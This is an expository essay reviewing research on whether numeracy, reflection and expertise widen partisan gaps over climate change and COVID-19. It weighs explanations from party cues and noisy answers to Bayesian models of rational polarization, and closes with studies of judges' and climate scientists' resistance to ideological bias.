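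The claim that numeracy magnifies this bias has not held up. The effect did not appear on average across five topics that divide Americans sharply, and Gustafsson and colleagues did not find it in Britain. Kahan and Peters' own replication and the Australian study do support the claim, so numeracy may magnify the bias on some topics or in some periods, but nobody has stated in advance which ones.

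Politics may still prevent numerate people from making full use of their skill. In Gustafsson and colleagues' first experiment, highly numerate people got 88 percent of the skin cream problems right but only 68 percent of the prayer room problems. In the second, the figures were 85 and 75 percent. People with low numeracy did no worse on the political problem. Kahan and colleagues saw a similar drop among their most numerate participants, from 75 percent on skin cream to 57 percent on gun control. But a drop in accuracy would widen the gap between parties only if numerate people made more of their mistakes in their own side's favour, and the later experiments did not find that they do.

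These results count against one explanation of the climate surveys, that numerate people are more divided because they check unwelcome numbers and accept welcome ones. They count less against Kahan's broader theory, because an experiment that shows everyone the same table doesn't test the other ways people might use their skills to support their side. These include finding congenial studies, inventing counter-arguments, and knowing which experts their side trusts. They could still widen the gap over years of reading about the climate, even if numerate people are no more biased than anyone else when they interpret a single table.

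## What else could produce the pattern in surveys?

If numerate people are no more biased than others when they read a table of data, the pattern in surveys needs another explanation. People who do well on science quizzes may differ from others in ways unrelated to how fairly they weigh evidence. They may hear more from their own side's politicians, answer survey questions more carefully, feel surer of their opinions, or know better which answers show loyalty to their party. Any of these differences could widen the gap between groups.

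### Party cues and the media

Zaller argues that partisans who follow politics closely take in more of what their leaders say. So knowledge and polarization may rise together because both come from following the news. A Republican who reads about politics every day learns how Congress works, and also hears many times that scientists exaggerate climate change. She may believe this because it comes from people she has found reliable on other subjects, not because she would lose friends by doubting it.

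COVID-19 provided a test, because politicians disagreed about the virus more openly in the United States than in Britain. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) surveyed 640 to 690 people in each country in March 2020, and similar numbers in Britain and the United States that December. They asked how risky people thought the virus was, what precautions they took, and whether they believed false claims about it. Their measure of sophistication combined science knowledge, numeracy, cognitive reflection and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense.

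In March, sophisticated people believed fewer false claims in all three countries, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was no wider among them. By December, the correlation between conservatism and belief in false claims had risen from 0.31 to 0.51 in the United States, but only from 0.14 to 0.21 in Britain. The American gap between parties was now also wider among sophisticated people. Each standard deviation of Republican identification went with 0.32 standard deviations more belief in false claims among people one standard deviation below average in sophistication, and 0.54 among those one standard deviation above.

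Pennycook and colleagues then controlled for how much people trusted liberal and conservative news outlets. The table shows the interaction between Republican identification and sophistication before and after this control. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Without media trust | With media trust |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims | 0.11* | 0.08 |
| Seeing the virus as a risk | -0.17* | -0.12* |
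| Taking precautions | -0.13* | -0.07 |

Controlling for media trust reduced the interactions by a quarter to a half, so media trust may explain part of the widening but not most of it. It explains much more of the gap itself. For a person of average sophistication, the effect of Republican identification on belief in false claims fell from 0.43 to 0.11 with the control.

One finding counts against the media explanation. If sophisticated people absorb more of their own side's message, the link between trusting conservative outlets and holding false beliefs should be strongest among them. Instead, it was less than half as strong among people one standard deviation above average in sophistication (0.22) as among people one standard deviation below (0.46). But the survey measured whether people trusted an outlet, not how much they watched it, and a person can be good at arithmetic without following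 the news.

The contrast between March and December is also weaker than it looks, because the clearest December results come from a new 14-question scale of party identification. With the liberal-conservative scale used in both surveys, the interaction was close to zero for false claims and -0.06 for risk both times.

Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, studied 12,490 people in 17 countries and found no strong evidence that political orientation changed how analytic thinking related to precautions or support for restrictions. They also found little political division, so there was little for analytic thinking to widen.

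If liberals and conservatives disagree only because they have heard different cues from their parties, they should give new information the same weight when they have equal reason to trust its source. If they are protecting an identity, they should discount information that favours the other side. *Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advicetaking* reports an experiment in which people became substantially more favourable to advisers from the other party after receiving feedback suggesting that those advisers were competent. Their earlier distrust therefore seems to have been at least partly an honest mistake.

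### Noisy answers

The measured gap can also widen with knowledge when people's actual beliefs are equally far apart at every level of knowledge. This happens if less-informed people answer at random more often, perhaps because they misread the question or have no opinion.

Suppose a survey measures belief in human-caused climate change from 1 to 7. Liberals' true beliefs average 5 and conservatives' average 3, however much they know, so the true gap is 2 points. Among the less informed, 40 percent of each group answer at random, and those random answers average 4. Among the better informed, only 10 percent answer at random. The average for less-informed liberals is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, and the other averages are calculated the same way.

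| | Less informed | Better informed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Observed gap | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of people who answer properly. In this example, knowledge has no effect on what anyone believes, yet the observed gap is 50 percent wider among the better informed, and informed conservatives look more sceptical than uninformed ones.

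Much less random answering would reproduce the result of the 2012 American climate survey, where the gap was about a fifth wider among high scorers. If high scorers never answered at random, 17 percent of low scorers would have to do so to produce that difference. For the same survey's question on nuclear power, the figure would be 42 percent, which seems high for people who gave sensible answers about climate change. Random answers also can't explain why better-informed people of both worldviews worried less about nuclear power.

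People's guesses may not be random. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), political scientists widely accept that people make up many survey answers on the spot. A Democrat who has no idea whether unemployment rose under a Republican president may guess that it did. If uninformed people's guesses divide by party as sharply as other people's beliefs do, guessing does not narrow the partisan gap among the uninformed.

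Noise should make every gap look wider among informed people, unless something else offsets it. The religious gap over nanotechnology and the Dutch gap over the number of immigrants did not widen with education, so noise is unlikely to fully explain the pattern. Researchers could test this directly by asking people the same questions twice, some weeks apart, and using the inconsistency in their answers to estimate the gap without noise. The corrected gap should be equally wide at every level of knowledge if noise is responsible, but should still widen with knowledge if identity protection is.

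McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, used a simpler check within one survey. They showed British adults two opposite versions of each of 23 claims about COVID-19, and excluded anyone who answered inconsistently on more than two claims. Only 10 of the 563 recruits failed, but all the recruits were paid volunteers from an online panel, and people in other surveys may take less care.

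### Misplaced confidence

People who think they understand a subject have less reason to defer to experts or keep learning. If people who do well on science quizzes also become too sure of their own judgement, they may hold their side's view more firmly than people who know they don't understand the subject well.

The best-known study of this kind is *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019). Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a 15-question science test. The more strongly people opposed the food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood the subject. They found a similar pattern for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering.

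Another 499 Americans in the same study were asked about climate change, and neither their test scores nor their self-rated understanding was significantly related to rejecting the scientific consensus. So overconfidence predicted people's views on a subject where liberals and conservatives agree, but not on climate change, where knowledge-linked polarization is clearest.

A later study led by Nicholas Light covered more subjects, and its first two surveys included 3,249 adults, according to PsyPost's *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*. Brown University's *People who disagree with scientists often overestimate their own scientific knowledge* (2022) reports that people who answered more factual questions correctly were more likely to agree with scientists, while those who scored badly but thought they understood a subject were more likely to disagree. Many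 of the people who said in July 2020 that they would definitely refuse a COVID-19 vaccine also claimed to understand thoroughly how one would work, but got basic questions about viruses and vaccines wrong.

McIntosh and colleagues object to measuring overconfidence by subtracting a test score from a self-rating. They describe a study of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz on COVID-19. The bottom quarter got about 35 percent right and the top quarter about 55 percent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtraction makes the bottom quarter look overconfident by 35 points and the top quarter by only 15, although both groups rated themselves about the same. The objection applies only partly to the study of genetically modified food, because self-rated understanding in that study rose with opposition even without subtraction.

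In their own survey, McIntosh and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer to a 30-question test of biology and probability. People who were more sceptical about COVID-19 knew less and were slightly less confident (a correlation of -0.12). This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics think they know best, though only 4 percent of the sample leaned towards scepticism overall. Someone could also be unsure about a biology question and still be sure that they understand vaccines.

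These studies mostly compare people who accept the science with people who reject it, but confidence can explain polarization only if it pushes the two sides apart. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* comes closer to showing this, because it reports high confidence among both strong supporters and strong opponents of science. However, *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about both genetically modified food and climate change.

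A better test would measure confidence and knowledge separately and see which widens the gap between liberals and conservatives when the other is held constant. Researchers could also lower people's confidence by asking them to explain step by step how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which often makes people notice what they don't know. The gap should then narrow if confidence caused it. If people are instead protecting their identity, there is no reason to expect the gap to narrow, because their friends expect the same opinion of them however well they can explain the warming.

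### Answers as declarations of loyalty

People may also answer survey questions to support their party rather than to report what they believe. A Democrat may know that unemployment fell under a Republican president and still tell a pollster that it rose. Informed partisans can do this more easily because they are more likely to know which answer makes their party look good. In that case, their answers would be more polarized than their beliefs.

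*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports that paying people for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab (2013), reports a larger reduction when people could also earn money by answering "don't know". This suggests that some of the gap comes from people who know they don't know the answer and guess in their party's favour.

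Supporters of the president's party usually describe the economy more favourably than the other party's supporters do. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked about the economy in two surveys of nationally representative samples. They offered some people money for accurate answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both reduced the difference between the parties. They conclude that many partisans give an answer that flatters their party when they know, or could work out, a less flattering one.

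Kahan's objection that such studies rely on online workers does not apply to these national samples, and the appeal worked without payment. But both treatments may make people think harder as well as answer more honestly. Some political scientists, including Adam Berinsky, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, think insincere answers are less common than the payment studies suggest.

Sincerity about climate change is harder to test. The researcher has to decide which answer to pay for, and will presumably choose the one climate scientists give. A sincere sceptic who wants the money will then give that answer too, so the gap will close whether or not anyone was insincere. Questions about unemployment avoid this problem as long as both sides trust the official figures.

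A smaller gap also isn't enough to show that loyalty explains the survey pattern. Payment would have to narrow the gap most among informed people. Khanna and Sood found that payment reduced bias among highly numerate people, which is encouraging for the loyalty explanation, but they tested how people read new data, not what they already believed. The result for "don't know" answers may even count against the explanation. If the people guessing in their party's favour are mostly uninformed, their guesses make the gap among the uninformed look wider than it is, so surveys understate how much polarization grows with knowledge.

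Paying people for correct answers could still help separate insincere answers from identity protection. Someone who already knows the truth can state it when paid to, but a small payment should not change a belief shaped by years of loyalty.

### How far the explanations combine, and whether they apply to experts

Several of these causes could operate at once, and each could be small. If 15 percent of low scorers and 5 percent of high scorers in the 2012 climate survey had answered at random, those answers alone would have widened the gap by 12 percent, more than half of the widening observed. Party cues or loyal answers would then only have to explain the rest. Nobody has measured all four causes in the same survey, so these shares are guesses.

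Party cues and identity protection are particularly hard to separate, because people may choose their news to suit their identity. A regression that controls for media trust would then remove some of the effect of identity along with the effect of the media. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show which comes first. They suggest that sophisticated people may also start with stronger beliefs, which would affect how they ought to respond to new evidence.

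Among professional experts, random answers are the least likely of the four causes, at least on questions in their own field. Overconfidence is more plausible. In the British survey, people who knew more were also more confident (a correlation of 0.26), and experts may carry that confidence into subjects they have not studied. Loyalty could also affect what experts say, especially under their own names, but paying them for correct answers can't reveal this when they disagree about which answers are correct.

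Selective exposure may be the most likely cause of the four. Experts take their cues more from teachers, colleagues and journals than from party leaders, and no one has time to read everything. Two economists who trained in different departments may have read different papers and learned to trust different people. They may then disagree more as they learn more, even if neither wants to please her colleagues.

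## When is it reasonable for better-informed people to move further apart?

Two people who reason equally well can read the same reports and end up further apart if they started with different views of the people who wrote them. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that sets how far evidence should change a belief, shows when this can happen.

### One agency, three readers

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 80 percent is the same as odds of 4 to 1.

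odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose Anna and Ben each think there is a 50 percent chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a chemical is a serious hazard. An agency then reports that it is. Anna thinks the agency would say this 80 percent of the time if the hazard were serious and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Her likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so her odds rise to 4 to 1. Ben thinks the agency would say this equally often in either case, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his odds stay at 1 to 1.

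Clara also starts at 50 percent, but she thinks the agency is more likely to say "serious" when the hazard isn't serious (60 percent of the time) than when it is (40 percent). Each "serious" report therefore multiplies her odds that the hazard is serious by two-thirds.

| Reports of "serious" | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Three | 98% | 50% | 23% |
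| Five | 99.9% | 50% | 12% |

All three follow the rule exactly. Anna and Clara are 40 points apart after one report and 88 points apart after five.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises any prior belief, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. So different priors alone can't send two people in opposite directions on the same evidence. They must also disagree about what the evidence indicates. A reader who thinks an agency's warnings are worthless as evidence will keep the same belief after hearing one. To become less worried, a reader has to believe that the agency is more likely to issue a warning when there is no hazard. That could be a reasonable belief about a campaign group that mostly takes up hazards regulators have already examined and dismissed, but it is much harder to defend about a national academy of sciences.

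Two people with opposed views sometimes both grow more confident after seeing the same data. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that some of these cases are consistent with correct updating in a model that includes people's other beliefs. Psychologists had long cited such cases as proof of irrationality.

A gap can also widen for a while when people agree completely about the source. If David starts at 10 percent and shares Anna's view of the agency, one report takes him to 31 percent and her to 80, so the gap grows from 40 points to 49. After five reports they are at 99.1 and 99.9 percent. A survey taken early in people's learning could therefore find more disagreement among those who have learned a little more.

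### Working out whom to trust

Most people are unsure how reliable a source is, and they judge it partly by whether its claims seem plausible. Suppose a believer is 90 percent confident that the hazard is serious, and a sceptic is 10 percent confident. Both think the agency is equally likely to be as reliable as Anna thinks or to be tossing a coin. The agency then reports that the hazard is serious.

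| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hazard is serious, before | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the hazard is serious, after | 94% | 17% |
| Chance that the agency is reliable, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the agency is reliable, after | 60% | 34% |

The believer now trusts the agency more and the sceptic trusts it less, so they will give its next report different weights, although they saw the same report and neither made a mistake. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) argue in *Reasoning about climate change* that when a climate argument conflicts with much of what a person believes, it can be more rational for her to conclude that the source is unreliable than that the rest of her beliefs are wrong.

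But the sceptic still moves towards the agency's view, from 10 percent to 17. A report from a source she doubts is weak evidence for its claim, not evidence against it. If she moved down instead, she would be counting her doubts about the agency twice, first to discount its report and then to treat the report as evidence against the claim.

### When learning must bring agreement

The statistician Leonard Savage made the classic argument in 1954 that a person who follows Bayes' rule will eventually learn the truth if she doesn't rule it out at the start and keeps receiving informative evidence. Two such people who see the same evidence will therefore end up agreeing, however different their initial beliefs.

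In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem. If neither of two people gives zero probability to something the other thinks could happen, their predictions of what they will observe next converge as they observe more.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people can agree about future observations and still disagree about what causes them. Suppose Anna and Ben, starting again from 50 percent, read thousands of reports by the agency's scientists and find that 70 percent call the hazard serious. Neither was sure beforehand how often such reports would be right. Anna thinks a figure of 70 percent is three times as probable if the hazard is serious as if it isn't, so she settles at 75 percent. Ben thinks that figure is half as probable if the hazard is serious as if it isn't, perhaps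 because he would expect near unanimity about a real danger, so he settles at 33 percent. They agree that the next report has about a 70 percent chance of saying "serious". Another thousand reports will confirm the 70 percent figure without changing their disagreement about the hazard.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that however little doubt two people have about what the evidence means, some form of that doubt would leave them far apart in the long run. Each can be almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't.

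The theorem shows only that a small doubt can cause permanent disagreement. Whether it does depends on how people treat surprising results. In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, disagreement lasts if the probability a person gives to a frequency falls slowly as the frequency gets further from what she expected. If the probability falls quickly, as in a bell curve, the two people still come to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs come very close together for a long period before they separate again.

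One of their examples shows why the meaning of evidence can change as it accumulates. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work, and is impressed by a candidate with three papers in it. If the candidate had 2,000 papers there, the president would begin to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, Acemoglu and colleagues observe that an economist who thinks peers have little influence on people will tend to suspect the data or methods of a study that finds a large influence, while an economist with a different prior accepts the result.

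### A funnel without bias

If knowing more means having received more evidence, polarization among the three readers of the agency's reports grows with knowledge. People like Anna and Ben would produce the pattern in the international surveys, where more educated people on the left were more accepting of climate science and education made less difference on the right. People like Anna and Clara would produce the pattern in Kahan's 2014 American survey, where better-informed conservatives were slightly further from the science than average conservatives.

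Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, looked for something like Clara's reasoning in real data. They gave people information about the scientific consensus on climate change and fitted a Bayesian network to the results. This kind of network maps which beliefs depend on which others and attaches a probability to each link, so it can represent someone whose opinion of climate scientists affects what she infers from their agreement. In the fitted model, support for free markets strongly influenced both belief in climate change and trust in climate scientists. A small number of American conservatives moved away from the consensus after hearing about it, which Cook and Lewandowsky attribute to active distrust of the scientists.

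That matches the requirement for opposite movement, since these people would have to see agreement among scientists as a bad sign, as someone who suspects collusion might. But researchers can fit many patterns if they choose the strength of the distrust after seeing the data, and a good fit doesn't show that the distrust was reasonable. The group was also small, so reasoning like Clara's can't account for most of the political gap. Reasoning like Ben's, which needs only indifference to what scientists say, could apply to many more people.

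In the surveys, the gap was also wider among people who scored higher on numeracy and reflection. Reflection is tested with puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem, and a high score doesn't show that someone has read more about the climate. The Bayesian account can explain these results only if reflective people take in more evidence or are better at fitting new evidence to what they already believe.

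### Identity or prior belief?

*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), argues that experiments like Kahan's often confound political identity with prior factual beliefs. In Kahan's experiment on the cognitive reflection test, for example, a liberal who learned that climate sceptics score higher on a test of open-mindedness had a partisan reason to reject the test, but also an ordinary one, because she already believed that sceptics were ignoring good evidence.

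People can rate evidence that fits their beliefs as more reliable without being biased. Suppose a source is right two times out of three, and a reader is 70 percent sure that a statement is true. The source has an 82 percent chance of being right if it says "true" and a 46 percent chance if it says "false". A reader who gives both answers equal weight as evidence, with the same likelihood ratio, should still rate the first as much more likely to be accurate.

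People's ratings of evidence can also be poor predictors of what they later believe. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. But they still became substantially more worried about getting the disease.

Party and prior belief overlap, but they are different enough to study separately. Bago and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree. In earlier correlational work they describe, both party and prior belief were associated with people's views on climate. But reflective people relied more than others on their prior beliefs when they judged evidence, and were no more partisan once researchers controlled for those beliefs.

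Bago and colleagues then ran an experiment to test the effect of thinking harder. They showed Americans six arguments about climate change, including that recent warming is faster than natural causes can explain and that it falls within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. Some could take as long as they liked, while others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots as they read.

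When people were free to think, their judgments of the arguments matched their prior beliefs about the climate more closely. Thinking did not increase the effect of party once the analysis accounted for those beliefs. It also didn't simply bring people closer to the scientific consensus, as the deficit model would predict. The first study asked about party and prior beliefs after the arguments, so reading the arguments may have affected the answers, but the second study moved those questions.

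Prior beliefs may also explain results from the pandemic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that Republicans and Democrats were equally good at interpreting numbers about COVID-19 measures. Accuracy varied widely between scenarios with identical numbers, which suggests that people's expectations about particular measures affected how they read the data.

### Comparing partisans with a benchmark

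To test whether people are biased, a researcher has to know what an unbiased person would conclude. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) designed a task in which Bayes' rule gives that conclusion. They showed 501 American online workers 16 political statements from fact-checking websites. Eight statements favoured each party, and four of each eight were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump.

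People rated how likely each of 16 statements was to be true and then saw a signal about it, the word TRUE or FALSE. They knew that each signal had a two-thirds chance of being accurate, so TRUE had a likelihood ratio of 2 and FALSE had a ratio of one-half. After going through all the statements, they rated them again. Someone who began at 60 percent (odds of 1.5 to 1) and saw TRUE should have ended at 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1), so an answer of 80 percent was 5 points too high.

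People who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. The correlation between test scores and the size of errors was -0.20, but it was only -0.06 and not statistically significant when Tappin and colleagues measured errors as ratios instead of differences. In a control version with the signals hidden, higher scorers were no closer to the Bayesian answer, so steadier answers alone do not explain the result.

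Reflective people were nearer the correct answer than unreflective people, both on signals that favoured their party and on signals that didn't. Unreflective people moved too little on the welcome signals and too far on the unwelcome ones, as if they were biased against their own side. The result looks at first like support for Kahan, because reflective people moved further than unreflective people on welcome signals and less far on unwelcome ones.

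Tappin and colleagues suspect that the apparent bias against one's own side came from erratic answers. Someone who rates a welcome statement at 80 percent and answers carelessly the second time has more room to go down than up. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about politics among unreflective people, but it still provides none that reflective people favoured their own party.

People in the first study might not have believed that the signals were right two-thirds of the time, and might have disagreed about how accurate they were. In the second study, with 1,004 people, the researchers therefore said only that the signals were usually accurate. After each signal, they asked people how accurate they thought the signals were overall, and they calculated a separate benchmark for each person. This time, people on average changed their minds less than their own benchmarks called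 for. More reflective people again came closer to the benchmark (a correlation of -0.18), and the most reflective responded about equally to welcome and unwelcome signals.

The second study used each person's own opinion of how accurate the signals were, so it did not count any bias in that opinion as an error. Someone who thought less of the signals after each unwelcome one would look like a perfect Bayesian. The first study avoided this problem by giving everyone the same accuracy figure, and its results were similar.

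A bigger limitation is that the statements were partisan but not closely tied to people's identities. Few people would lose a friend over their view of the unemployment rate, so Kahan's theory predicts little bias here, however reflective people are. Tappin and colleagues accept that effects might be stronger on entrenched issues such as gun control. A one-word signal also gives a clever partisan no details to criticize, unlike an argument or a study.

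### Where do the prior beliefs come from?

Bayes' rule specifies how to update a belief, but not whether the starting belief was reasonable. Suppose a reader with Anna's view of the agency has ignored five reports out of loyalty to her group. She is at 50 percent when she ought to be at 99.9. If she updates correctly on the sixth report, she will move to 80 percent. A researcher who measured her belief just before the sixth report will record no bias.

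This strengthens Kahan's reply that identity shapes prior beliefs too. If it does, controlling for prior beliefs removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Bago and colleagues accept that party may influence prior beliefs, but note that family, experience and judgements of whom to trust do so as well. They add that beliefs can influence which party a person chooses. They claim only that an effect of prior beliefs is not evidence of political motives, which is right, but such an effect isn't evidence against those motives either.

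Distrust raises the same problem. Clara may have noticed that the agency's past warnings tended to be false, or she may have decided not to trust it when she heard what it said about this chemical. In Kahan's terms, she should weigh its reports by "truth-seeking criteria" that are independent of her cultural identity. Her distrust is easier to defend if she held it before she knew the agency's conclusion, applies it when the agency says something she likes, and would give it up if the warnings proved accurate.

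The sceptic who lowered her trust in the agency from 50 to 34 percent fails the first of these conditions, but she isn't biased, because a surprising claim is some evidence that its source is unreliable. Whether a loss of trust is reasonable depends on its size, and researchers seldom know the right size outside a worked example.

### Lopsided scrutiny and predictable change

Some philosophers defend even the habit of checking unwelcome evidence more closely. Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that how strongly a study supports a conclusion depends partly on which other explanations of its results a person knows. Someone who examines an unwelcome study closely may discover a real alternative explanation, and she would be wrong to ignore it even if she looked only because she disliked the result. But if she realizes that she never looks as hard at studies she likes, she has reason to suspect that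 they contain flaws she hasn't found, and to be less confident than her objections alone would justify.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) starts from the fact that people can often foresee how their opinions will change, which the ordinary Bayesian defence can't accommodate. In 1961, for example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether philosophers should distinguish statements that are true because of their meaning from those that depend on facts about the world. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict what he would come to think at each.

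Standard Bayesians can't reasonably expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. Before the agency's first report, Anna thinks it is equally likely to report "serious", which would raise her probability for "serious" to 80 percent, or "not serious", which would lower it to 20. The average is 50 percent, which is her current probability. If she expected the report to leave her more worried on average, she ought to be more worried now. So differences in trust can make it reasonable for people to drift apart, but only if they couldn't foresee which way they would drift.

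Dorst's solution depends on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure how confident she should be. He imagines Haley, who has a few seconds to decide whether letters and blanks such as "P_A_ET" can be completed to make a word (here, "planet"). There is a 50 percent chance that a word exists, and when one does, she finds it half the time. If she finds a word, she knows the letters can be completed. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may be missing an obvious one.

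The table compares what she should believe afterwards on the standard view and on Dorst's.

| | Chance | Standard view | Dorst's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word but she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst thinks that when Haley fails to find a word that is there, the letters often still look like a word, and that this should make her more confident that there is one, even though she can't be sure of the resemblance. Her beliefs are then never less accurate than on the standard view, and sometimes more accurate. But her confidence rises on average from 50 to 58 percent, and she can predict this rise. Over a long series of such steps, she can expect each one to make her more accurate and still predictably end up with opinions she now thinks are wrong.

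Dorst argues that people's existing beliefs make it easier for them to recognize flaws in arguments against their side, so looking for flaws can rationally push them further towards what they already think.

Dorst's argument is weakest when Haley misses the word. Standard Bayesians reply that she has learned only that she didn't find one, which is also true when no word exists, so she should be 33 percent confident that there is a word in both cases. Dorst's figure of 67 percent requires her to respond correctly to a hint that she can't be sure is there.

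His account also doesn't clearly predict that skill will increase polarization. A skilled reader finds more flaws in arguments she dislikes, but she is also better at telling when an argument has none. A reader who never missed a flaw would face no ambiguity, and her opinions would not drift in a predictable direction.

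## Does professional training protect experts?

Unlike most people in these surveys and experiments, professional experts have spent years learning the disputed subject, and they answer to colleagues who know it equally well. Their training might protect them from identity-protective cognition, or it might give them better arguments for their own side. Some of the best evidence that training protects experts comes from studies of judges.

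### Two cases with a political twist

About three-quarters of Americans think that judges' personal politics influence their decisions. Studies that link judges' rulings to their ideology seem to support this view, but Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, see two problems with them. The cases that reach court are more likely than others to divide judges, so studying them exaggerates how often judges disagree. Some laws also require a moral judgement, so a liberal and a conservative judge can rule differently while both follow the law.

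Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone ruled on two imaginary cases. In the first, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "other debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to prevent illegal entry.

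Members of the public ruled very differently depending on who left the containers, although this has no bearing on whether the containers are debris. Among hierarchical individualists, 77 percent ruled against the aid workers and 41 percent against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52 and 74 percent.

In the second case, a police officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant was on the other side of the abortion debate. Depending on the version, the centre either provided information about abortion or counselled women against it. The law punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information, and the officer said he hadn't known about the ban. For this case, the team compared hierarchical communitarians with egalitarian individualists because abortion tends to divide these groups.

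The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their worldview than when it didn't, with margins of error in brackets.

| | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | -1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | -6 (±20) | -5 (±14) | -5 (±12) |

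Clear majorities of judges and lawyers decided that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read. This is stronger evidence than Kahan's earlier experiments provide, because a person's opinion of immigration has no bearing on whether a water container is junk, so prior beliefs are a less plausible explanation for the public's bias.

The experiment makes it very unlikely that judges are as biased as the public, but it can't rule out a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculate that their result for judges is 20 times as probable with no bias as with a 10-point bias, but only 2.7 times as probable as with a 5-point bias. For lawyers, the data fit no bias and a 5-point bias equally well.

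The law students seem to have been about half as biased as the public. This suggests that the protection comes from training and practice, since people who have chosen law but not finished learning it have less protection than lawyers. But the difference between students and lawyers is only 10 points, with a margin of error of about 20, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Why a judge might not notice the politics

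Kahan and colleagues explain the result with the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's idea of "situation sense", an ability to recognize what type of case one is looking at. Llewellyn used it to explain why lawyers agree so often even though legal rules are so vague. Strong chess players have a similar ability. Thousands of hours of practice have taught them to see which positions are promising, even though they don't calculate more moves ahead than other players. On this account, a judge who reads about the police officer sees a familiar problem about ignorance of the law and doesn't focus on the abortion debate.

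If the explanation is right, training should protect experts only on the questions it covers, and the study seems to confirm this. Worldview divided judges and lawyers about as much as it divided the public over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana.

The study used an experiment for the legal cases, changing only the identity of the people involved, but an ordinary survey for the questions about risk. Judges may therefore have disagreed about the climate because they trusted different sources, not because they were protecting an identity. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to give judges a non-legal task such as the gun control table.

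The legal cases may also have been too easy for lawyers. Between 82 and 95 percent of lawyers in the relevant cultural groups found that the police officer had broken the law, so worldview could have made little difference. Harder cases might divide them. In an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, judges' politics affected whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they admitted evidence on its deterrent effect. Kahan and colleagues argue that this split doesn't show bias, because the constitutional question calls for a moral judgement. That is a fair defence, but it means that training doesn't make judges agree on some of the most important questions they decide.

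### Climate scientists

Kahan and colleagues think climate scientists probably have the same kind of protection within their own field, though they say only a study of the scientists themselves could settle it. Surveys show that scientists who know more about climate change agree more about it. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* describes a 2009 survey in which 80 percent of Earth scientists said humans were causing global warming, compared with 97.4 percent of those actively publishing on the climate.

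A survey ten years later, *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021), found more agreement. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7 percent said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, including every expert who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019.

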